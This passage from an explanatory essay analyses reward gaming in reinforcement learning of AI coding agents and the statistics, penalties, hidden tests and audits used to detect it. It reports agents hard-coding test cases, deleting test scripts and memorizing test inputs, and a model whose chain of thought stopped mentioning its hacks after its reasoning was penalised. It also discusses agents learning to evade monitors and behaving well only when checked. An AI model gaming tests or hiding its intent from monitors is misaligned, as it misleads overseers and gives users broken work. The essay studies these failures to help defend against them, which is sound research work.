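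### Constraints on many subgroups

The natural reply is to check many overlapping subgroups at once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) develops **multicalibration** for programs that predict probabilities, such as a person's chance of repaying a loan. A predictor is calibrated on a group if about 10% of the members given a 10% chance of repaying do repay, and likewise for every other predicted value. A predictor can be calibrated on a large group by giving every member the group's average, which is unfair to the best-qualified members. Multicalibration therefore requires calibration on every group in a chosen collection, including groups within groups.

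The coding agent's team could use this to replace its single 5% target. The team would train a predictor on human work to estimate the chance that a task needs a test edit, and make the predictor multicalibrated. It would then compare the number of test edits the agent makes in each group of tasks with the predicted number.

The number of examples that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million doubles it. But halving the permitted error multiplies their bound on the number of examples by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 2.8. The predictor loses almost no accuracy by meeting the constraints.

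Small groups are still hard to check. Detecting a rise in test edits from 5% to 6% takes about 3,100 outputs, as calculated earlier. If a group makes up 1% of tasks, the team needs about 310,000 outputs to get that many from the group, unless it deliberately samples more tasks from that group.

Computation is a harder limit. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson et al. repeatedly looks for a group on which the predictions are wrong and corrects them, and its running time generally grows in proportion to the number of groups. Just 20 yes-or-no attributes give about a million combinations. Hébert-Johnson et al. and Kearns et al. both prove that avoiding a search through all the groups is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that does slightly better than chance when there may be no available rule that fits the data well. Researchers believe that no efficient method solves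 this problem in every case. Ordinary learning methods still often find the groups with wrong predictions, and Kearns et al. used simple regression to train classifiers with roughly equal error rates across groups defined by 18 attributes.

No team can require the right rate in every conceivable subgroup. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassified. Likewise, the coding agent has a gaming rate of 100% on the tasks that it gamed, but the team can't define that group without already knowing which tasks those are. The team has to define groups by attributes it can see in advance, such as language, project or type of task.

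Subgroup constraints also don't discourage hard-coding. Even with a separate λ for every group, the λ terms cancel between two outputs for the same task if neither edits the tests. The agent could match the human rate of test edits in every group and still hard-code answers in all of them.

### Features closer to the true objective

Reducing hard-coding requires a different constraint feature. With several features, λφ becomes a sum of terms and cancels only for outputs that agree on every feature. Adding a feature helps to the extent that it separates gamed outputs from honest ones. Counting the comments in the code, for example, would divide the outputs more finely but do little to distinguish the two. The ideal feature would be the true objective, since outputs with the same value would be equally good, but measuring it requires the expert review that the statistic was meant to replace.

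In the *EvilGenie* experiments, the rate of test edits was a poor measure of reward gaming because it missed hard-coding and flagged correct solutions. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code never modified or deleted a test file. But on nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers, Codex hard-coded test cases in four and Claude Code in three. Google's Gemini CLI deleted the testing script in six cases where its solution was correct, apparently because it had learned to clean up after itself.

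Hidden tests are closer to what the user wants. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures gaming as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones. Its 30 tasks range from a small parser to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might require both in one query.

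Every agent could pass nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorized the test inputs. Counting edits to test files would have missed this because the agent didn't need to edit any, but hidden tests with new inputs expose it.

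Honest work can also produce a gap between visible and hidden test results. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which also divides tests into visible and hidden sets, cautions that honest code can pass the first and fail the second. In SpecBench, weaker models had larger gaps, which could reflect more gaming or less skill at making features work together. *BAITBENCH* (2026) found that most solutions from machine-learning agents did at least slightly worse on hidden data, and that the runs its judge labelled as hacking had much larger gaps. The judge had seen the hidden scores, so the comparison mainly confirms that its labels are consistent. To detect gaming, a team would need to know the usual gap for honest work and look for larger ones.

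The earlier calculation also shows how much a better feature can help. The rule for outputs that pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones flags 80% of the coding agent's gamed outputs, 10% of its honest ones and 38% overall. Suppose the team caps the overall rate at 10%, the rate for honest work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed, fails hidden tests | 32% | 8.4% |
| Gamed, not flagged by hidden tests | 8% | 11.6% |
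| Honest, fails hidden tests | 6% | 1.6% |
| Honest, not flagged by hidden tests | 54% | 78.4% |

Total gaming falls from 40% to 20%, lower than a complete ban on test edits would achieve, and the policy moves slightly less far from π_R (0.20 nats against 0.22). But gaming that the hidden tests don't flag becomes more common, for the same reason that hard-coding did under the first cap. EvilGenie includes three real cases, in which Claude Code's solutions passed both sets of tests by exploiting gaps in their coverage without solving the general problem.

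Thorough enough tests can remove most of the gaming. When Beigi and colleagues switched another copy of their cheating model to a reward based on the complete test suite, cheating fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps they restored the original, exploitable tests, and cheating rose back above 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

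## Is staying close to a trusted model a sufficient check?

A limit on test edits or hidden-test failures constrains only behaviour that someone thought to count. The KL penalty, the most widely used constraint on a whole distribution, penalizes any departure from the reference model, including tricks that nobody has imagined. Its users hope that the reward is accurate on the outputs the reference model usually produces, and that a policy that stays close to that model won't reach outputs where the reward is wrong.

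### Distance without direction

The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, but not in which direction. On the hard programming task from earlier, the reference model passes the visible tests honestly 1% of the time, passes by editing a test file another 1%, and otherwise fails. The table compares three policies that each pass 99.8% of the time.

| How the policy passes | KL divergence from the reference model |
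|---|---|
| Always honestly | 4.6 nats |
| Always by editing tests | 4.6 nats |
| Half each way | 3.9 nats |

The honest policy and the fully gamed one are equally far from the reference model, and the penalty is lower for the mixture than for either. The survey by Wang and colleagues makes the same criticism in general terms, calling divergence tracking "oblivious to the semantic direction of a policy shift". In their example, a policy adopts a flattering tone, which can raise its reward while barely changing the divergence.

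A stronger penalty therefore tends to suppress learning along with gaming. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a model that learned, during reinforcement learning on coding tasks, to define its own test-running function that always passes. Without a penalty, up to 49.8% of its responses combined this function with a wrong solution. A heavier KL penalty reduced the cheating but also kept accuracy within three points of the untrained model's. The paper's own regularizer cut cheating to almost zero and kept most of the accuracy gain, so preventing the cheating did not require suppressing the learning.

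### A rare exploit with a very high score

Suppose the reference model produces some exploit once in a million outputs, and the trained policy produces it in 1% of outputs. The exploit has become 10,000 times as common, but the divergence is only

0.01 ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

That is less than the 0.094 nats needed to reduce the coding agent's test edits from 20% to 5%. If ordinary outputs score 0 on average and the 1% that use the exploit score 1,000, the mean proxy reward rises by about 10. The other 99% of outputs can be just as good as before, so users gain nothing.

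A large enough penalty weight β would suppress the exploit, but the policy would then learn almost nothing from ordinary differences in quality. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(1,000/β), so holding the exploit at 1% requires a β of about 108. At that β, an output that scores one point more than another gains less than 1% in relative odds.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can earn arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily little divergence from the trusted model when the reward is **heavy-tailed**, meaning that the chance of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. They pick a threshold t and raise the share of outputs that score above it to c/t, where c is any fixed positive number. Those outputs add at least about c to the mean reward, however high the threshold.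 As t grows, the policy produces them less often, and the divergence falls to zero.

The table continues the example with c = 10, so the mean proxy reward rises by about 10 in every row. In the heavy-tailed case, an exploit with ten times the score is a hundred times rarer in the reference model. In the light-tailed case, an exploit's probability shrinks exponentially with its score.

| Score of the exploit | Policy's rate | Reference rate, heavy tail | Divergence | Reference rate, light tail | Divergence |
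|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 0.082 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ | 0.011 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.130 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0013 | 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ | 0.137 |

With a light tail, aiming for higher scores doesn't get around the penalty, because exploits become rare too quickly as their scores rise. Kwa and colleagues prove that a small divergence then allows only a small change in the mean. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that, for normally distributed rewards, a divergence of K nats can raise the mean by at most √(2K) standard deviations. At 0.082 nats, that is 0.4 standard deviations. The exploit that scores 1,000 raises the mean by about seven standard deviations, if the quality of ordinary outputs has a standard deviation of 1.

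The limit for light tails also explains why heavy-tailed error is so bad for users. If the true value of outputs is light-tailed and only the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy that barely diverges from the trusted model can have an enormous proxy reward, but its true value must stay close to the trusted model's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

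The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, so true value could grow too. Training also can't reinforce an exploit until it has sampled it. A run that samples 100,000 outputs has about a 10% chance of producing a one-in-a-million exploit, unless earlier training has made the exploit more common.

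A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. The coding agent receives at most 1 per task, so raising any single exploit to 1% of outputs adds at most 0.01 to its average reward. But a bound can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits are heavy-tailed. If its developers clipped its rewards to a fixed range, it would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

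### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and one called Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

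Random sampling reveals little about very rare outputs, so the study also used a search algorithm to find inputs that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own texts, and had a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸² under the chat model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. A policy with the same divergence could gain far more by producing only the top 1 in roughly 600,000 of the chat model's ordinary outputs. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, though, so a better exploit may exist.

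Light tails are reassuring only if the reward's errors are also independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that when value and error are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit. This can fail if the errors merely average zero at every level of true value. In their counterexample, true value follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the mean, but has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. Very high scores then come mostly from mediocre outputs with large positive errors. As selection favors higher and higher scores, the average true value of the selected outputs returns to zero, even though all the tails are light.

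### Over-optimization curves

Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence best explains an earlier result. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preferences, then optimized policies against the proxies.

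The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted constants a and c that differ between the two methods, the gold score followed

- d(a − c d) when the policy wrote n answers and the proxy picked the best;
- d(a − c ln d) under reinforcement learning.

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2c) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to the best of 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results up to the best of 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller c, so policies optimized against them could move further before quality fell.

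The divergence at which quality peaks in these curves depends on the optimization method, so a stopping point chosen for one method may not suit another. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than picking the best of n samples for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the two, and note that a very small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

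Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty itself. At any given divergence, policies trained with the penalty had a higher proxy score than policies trained without it, but no higher gold score. The penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, so the decline also occurs outside reinforcement learning.

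How far a policy can safely move also depends on how much data the proxy learned from. Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. True performance grew roughly as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, the budget should grow with that logarithm, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. A team that keeps its usual KL budget while training a reward model on much less data is therefore taking a larger risk.

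### Comparing the situations a policy reaches

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan still keep the new policy close to a trusted one, but they measure closeness differently. Their first change is to compare **occupancy measures**, which describe how often each policy reaches each situation and what it does there. The usual penalty compares only the actions the two policies would choose in the same situation.

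Comparing a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy can miss small changes that add up, while comparing the situations the two policies lead to can reveal them. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost the same as the trusted policy, action by action. Over time, though, the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range, which the comparison of situations detects. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that answers once, and for the coding agent as long as its tasks don't affect one another.

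The second change is to replace KL with the **chi-squared divergence**,

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_π[π/π_ref − 1].

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. When the one-in-a-million exploit rises to 1%, the ratio is 10,000 and its logarithm is 9.2. The chi-squared divergence is therefore about 100, while the KL divergence is 0.082.

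The researchers prove that true reward must improve if a policy raises

average proxy reward − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the trusted policy and r is its correlation with the true reward there. Suppose true value has a standard deviation of 1, and the exploit adds 1,000 to the proxy and nothing to true value. Then σ is 1.41 and r is 0.71, which makes σ√(1 − r²) equal to 1. The exploit raises the proxy by 10, and the penalty is √100, also 10. The formula thus credits the exploit with no improvement at all, which is correct.

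This answer requires knowing r. A team that estimated r from 10,000 outputs of the reference model would have a 99% chance of seeing no exploit. If no exploit appeared, the proxy would seem to match true value perfectly, the estimate of r would be 1, and the formula would give a penalty of zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths. They estimated the divergence between the two policies by training a second network to distinguish the situations each one reached. The table shows the median true reward over five runs at the best strength for each method. Higher is better, and each row has its own scale.

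| Environment | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. For glucose control, most of the further gain came from comparing situations as well as actions, since KL on both scored −48.9. For the chatbot, the penalties differed only in the choice of divergence, and chi-squared's advantage over KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs. The comparison also makes every penalty look somewhat better than it would in practice, because choosing the best strength required knowing the true reward.

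### Sharp peaks in the reward

Some developers have stopped using the KL penalty where a rule can check the answer. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) cite the recipes for GLM-4.5 and Olmo in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and say that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. Their replacement, gradient regularization, does not measure distance from the reference model.

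They argue that gamed outputs often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. For example, an AI judge might give a wrong answer full marks because of one odd piece of formatting, and a small change to that formatting would lose the marks. True quality seldom changes so abruptly between similar answers, so a sharp peak suggests an error in the proxy. **Gradient regularization** discourages such peaks by maximizing

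J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the model's weights, and γ sets the strength. The method estimates the extra term by computing the gradient a second time after a small shift in the weights. On one mathematics task, this lengthened each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the answers takes 7.4 seconds.

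The first row below shows how often an AI judge preferred answers to general requests over reference answers. The other rows show accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Task and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, AI judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
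| Mathematics, AI judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, rule-based reward, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

Without a penalty, models trained against the AI judge learned to add extra brackets and invented HTML tags that confused it. In the 0.5B run, the gradient grew as this began, so its size might also be a useful warning sign. The last row shows that the KL penalty can reduce accuracy when the reward is harder to game, as accuracy was eight points lower with the penalty than without one. The mathematics results are stronger evidence than those for general requests, because the model that judged the general requests had also supplied the preferences for training.

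The method's theory assumes that actions vary continuously, but words are discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may favour a flat but wrong peak. The coding agent may have found one. Once it has disabled a failing test, the change passes almost regardless of the rest of the code, so many similar outputs earn the same reward. A small change might more easily break an honest fix to a difficult bug.

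Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, address direction more explicitly. They found that the main directions of the weight updates changed much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. Their method keeps only the part of each update that lies within a set of directions learned from a clean run. On mathematical reasoning, this delayed the exploitation of shortcuts but did not prevent it, and it preserved more of the model's performance. The method also requires a clean run to learn from.

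### Finding the errors before training

All of these methods leave the faulty reward in place. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) instead ask which outputs an expert should label to repair the reward. They analyse a case where the reference model rarely produces bad outputs and an AI judge overrates them.

Suppose one in a thousand of the reference model's outputs is bad. The judge gives bad outputs a reward of 1 when the correct reward is −1, and it correctly gives all other outputs 0. Its mean squared error on the reference model's outputs is only 0.004, so it looks very accurate. But with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a bad output by exp(10), and 96% of its outputs are bad. The KL penalty subtracts 0.64 from the policy's objective, which is less than the 0.96 it gains in reward. The penalty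 can therefore fail even when the reward is bounded and so has no heavy tail.

An expert who labels 100 of the reference model's outputs has about a 10% chance of seeing even one bad output. **Envelope sampling** therefore draws outputs from a policy optimized against the uncorrected judge, with extra weight on that policy's rarer outputs. Experts label these outputs, the team uses the labels to correct the judge, and training starts again from the reference model. In tests on clinical note writing and flattery, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced gaming, but correcting it with the reference model's outputs did not.

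The supporting theory assumes that the true reward lies within a set distance of the judge's scores. Dandapanthula and colleagues admit that a team typically cannot verify this. The method also relies on experts who can recognise a bad output.

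## What happens when the policy is trained against the statistic?

Penalising the coding agent for its rate of hidden-test failures, rather than only using the rate to trigger an alarm, trains the agent to lower the rate. That may be easier than stopping the behaviour the rate is meant to indicate. Goodhart's law then applies to the check as well as to the original reward.

### A detector inside the reward

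Before the hidden tests' overall flag rate is capped, the earlier formula for correcting noisy labels can recover the true share of gaming from that rate. Capping the rate at 10% halves the gaming but also makes the formula's estimate useless.

| | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs flagged | 38% | 10% |
| Gamed outputs flagged | 80% | 42% |
| Honest outputs flagged | 10% | 2% |
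| Gaming estimated from the flag rate | 40% | 0% |
| Actual gaming | 40% | 20% |

The hidden tests are the same as before. But the policy now produces fewer flagged outputs of both kinds, so the error rates the team measured before training no longer apply.

In this calculation, 84% of flagged outputs and 13% of unflagged ones are gamed both before and after the cap, because the exponential tilt preserves the mix within each group. A team that knew those two shares could still work out that gaming was at 20%. But the shares stay fixed only while the policy reweights outputs it already produced. If it learns a new trick that the hidden tests miss, the share of gaming among unflagged outputs rises.

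*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses why training would favour such tricks. Its agent earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. Training then favours violations whenever they bring more expected reward, after penalties, than following the rules. For example, suppose the coding agent earns 1 for passing a hard task and loses 2 if its gaming is detected. Honest work passes 10% of the time, so it earns 0.1 on average. Gaming always passes, so it earns 1 − 2d on average, where d is the chance of detection. Gaming therefore earns more than honest work if d is below 45%.

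Raising the penalty to 10 lowers that threshold to 9%. It also makes evasion more valuable, because a trick that the monitor detects half the time now earns −4 on average, while an undetectable one still earns 1. Baum concludes that more training can reduce safety by making the agent better at evading the monitor, and that improving the monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive to evade it.

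The analysis shows what training favours, but a real run's progress in that direction also depends on which tricks the policy happens to find. When the Qwen team penalized the runs that its monitor flagged, the share that passed without a flag rose by about 20 percentage points. Some of that gain could be undetected gaming, but it would be surprising if all of it were.

### Google's accidental experiment

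Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is useful for monitoring because it sometimes mentions a shortcut the model is about to take. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

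| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of hacking-related terms | Fell by 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |
| Solution characteristics associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |

The first and last figures are relative changes. The solutions suggest that gaming increased, but someone who counted only the hacking-related terms would have concluded that it had more than halved.

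A rough calculation shows how misleading the word count was. If the number of hacks rose in line with the suspicious characteristics, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Unacknowledged hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly acknowledged hacks would have fallen from 89 to 80. That is a drop of only about 10%, far less than the drop in the vocabulary associated with them.

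In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, though both runs seem to have been small, and the penalized one was not part of training any production model. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

A penalty aimed at something else may have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that adding a KL penalty led a model to hack while its reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. This may be because the reference model rarely writes about cheating, so honest-sounding reasoning adds less to the divergence. A team could therefore make the reasoning less informative without ever scoring it directly.

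### A sample chosen to look fair

A company can also improve a statistic without changing its system, if it controls which outputs an auditor sees. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) demonstrates this with a simulated lender that favours one group of applicants, approving 70% of them and 50% of the other group. The lender publishes 200 of its 1,000 decisions as evidence of fairness.

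The lender chooses which records to publish so that both groups have nearly the same approval rate and the published applicants otherwise resemble the full set as closely as possible. Posterior regularization also makes the smallest change that satisfies a constraint. The lender measures change by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the records would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

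The auditor has a separate random sample of 200 applicants and tests whether the published incomes come from the same distribution. When the lender aimed for a 60% approval rate in both groups, the test rejected the published sample about 5% of the time, as often as it would reject an honest sample, so it provided no protection. A cruder method, which matched the approval rates and ignored the incomes, was easier to detect. Fukuchi and colleagues similarly hid racial bias in COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They published 2,000 of 4,000 records, and the auditor's measure could not distinguish them from a random selection.

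The auditor in the lending example knew the comparison applicants' incomes but not the lender's decisions about them, which would have revealed the 20-point gap. Fukuchi and colleagues conclude that passing such an audit is not sufficient evidence of fairness, and that society needs other ways to certify the results. For the coding agent, a sensible rule would have auditors draw their own sample from the complete log of changes.

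That rule fails if the policy behaves differently when someone is checking. Baum warns that agents able to recognise alignment training may learn to follow safety rules only in that setting. Every output in the auditor's sample would then be genuine, but the sample would provide little evidence of how the agent ordinarily works.

### Teachers who did not know the statistic

Statistics can be much more informative when the people being checked have not adapted to them. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Jacob and Levitt looked for cheating by teachers in Chicago's public schools, using students' answers to every question on standardized tests from 1993 to 2000. They designed their statistics after the tests were taken, so the teachers could not have adapted to them.

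They used two indicators for each classroom:

- **Score changes.** Cheating raises scores without raising knowledge, so a large gain one year should precede a small gain or a decline the next.
- **Suspicious answers.** This combines four measures, such as whether many students gave the same unlikely block of answers and whether a class missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

Either indicator can have an innocent cause. A talented teacher can produce a large gain, and students who studied the same topic closely may answer alike. Jacob and Levitt therefore looked at how often the two indicators occurred together. They were only weakly related over most of the range, but unusual score changes were far more common in the classrooms with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt used the excess over what ordinary classrooms would predict to estimate how many classrooms cheated, without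 having to decide which ones did.

Cheating occurred in an estimated 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms a year, depending on the cutoffs. The method found no cheating in imaginary classrooms made by shuffling students. After 1996, when the district raised the stakes of the tests, especially for low-achieving students, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in others.

Jacob and Levitt also altered answer sheets themselves to see how much cheating the method would miss. When they corrected six answers for half a class, the method caught fewer than 60% of cases if the answers formed a block, and 34% if they were scattered. A teacher who knew about the search for blocks could therefore have considerably lowered the risk of being caught by scattering the changes. Very extensive cheating was hard to hide even with scattered changes. The score indicator probably helps detect it, because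 a teacher who cheats to raise scores can't avoid raising them.

The strongest check came in spring 2002, when the district retested more than 100 classrooms under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports large declines in the classrooms its method had identified as likely cheaters. Classrooms with large original gains but no other signs of cheating kept their gains, as did randomly selected classrooms. The comparison with high-gain classrooms is important because a test based only on score jumps would have flagged them too.

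An even simpler statistic revealed manipulation of scores on New York's Regents exams, which high-school students take to graduate. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) found too few scores just below the pass mark and too many at or just above it. Teachers graded their own schools' papers, and an extra point or two on a borderline paper could pass for ordinary leniency, so the pattern was obvious only in a histogram of many papers.

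The same weights produce all of a trained policy's outputs, so training could smooth out that histogram in a way no single teacher could have, even one who knew about it. If a team penalized a pile-up at the pass mark, the policy could learn to keep inflating scores but spread them over a wider range.

### Holding statistics out of training

One remedy is to put some statistics in the reward and use others only for monitoring. Suppose the coding agent's team caps test edits at 5% and monitors hidden-test failures without penalizing them. Gaming then falls to 28.75%. If the hidden tests detect both of the agent's tricks equally well, they flag about 30% of outputs, and the old formula gives the correct share of gaming. Capping hidden-test failures instead would reduce gaming to 20%, but the formula would estimate it at zero. To keep the estimate accurate, the team has to accept almost nine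 percentage points more gaming.

Whether training on the hidden tests is worthwhile depends on what else the team can measure. If it has no other good check, I would keep the tests out of training, because a team that believes gaming has stopped is unlikely to look for the remaining 20%. A team with regular expert audits can more safely train on them.

Keeping a signal out of training also requires reliable engineering. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning ("chain of thought", or CoT) of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of episodes. This was at least the company's second such incident. The post also says that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning in its risk assessment, so the mistakes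 may not reflect its care in other areas. It credits OpenAI with apparently avoiding the problem.

Even without such accidents, developers can put indirect pressure on a held-out statistic by discarding runs that trigger an alarm. Suppose 10% of training runs produce an honest policy, and the alarm goes off for 80% of gaming policies and 5% of honest ones. By the same calculation as for the misalignment test described earlier, the first policy that passes has a 35% chance of being honest. Repeating the same check won't improve those odds if it gives the same result each time, because any gaming policy that remains is one the check misses. If a second alarm had the same error rates but unrelated misses, a policy that passed both would have a 71% chance of being honest.

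To avoid this selection completely, the team would have to release or keep training a policy it has reason to distrust, which would defeat the purpose of an alarm. A better compromise is to limit the number of retries, record every discarded run, and reserve a fresh statistic for the final choice. Discarding runs also exerts less pressure than training against the statistic. Picking one of fifty independent runs can make any kind of policy at most fifty times as likely, so an evasive policy that arises in one run in a million remains rare. That limit no longer applies if the developers adjust each new run in response to the last alarm.

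Another option is to change the statistics from time to time. The new statistic must be one the policy has not trained against. Switching at random among several penalties during training adds little protection, because on average it is the same as applying a smaller version of each penalty all the time. Each new statistic also requires a new baseline from trusted work, and the team can no longer compare this month's rate with last year's.

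New statistics may become less effective even if nobody trains on them. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports, from informal observation, that as the company scaled up reinforcement learning, agents found more complex hacks that were harder to detect. A more capable policy may have more ways to raise its reward, including some that barely affect the usual statistics.

The audit correction described earlier still works on a statistic that training has distorted. After the cap on hidden-test failures, a review of 200 random changes would find on average 23 gamed changes that the tests missed and 3 honest ones that they flagged. The difference, 20 out of 200, adds 10 percentage points to the 10% flag rate, giving the correct 20%. At $100 per review, each audit costs $20,000, and it misses any gaming that the reviewers can't recognise. If the team later uses the reviewers' labels as a reward,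 training will favour changes that mislead the reviewers, so at least some audits also have to stay out of training.
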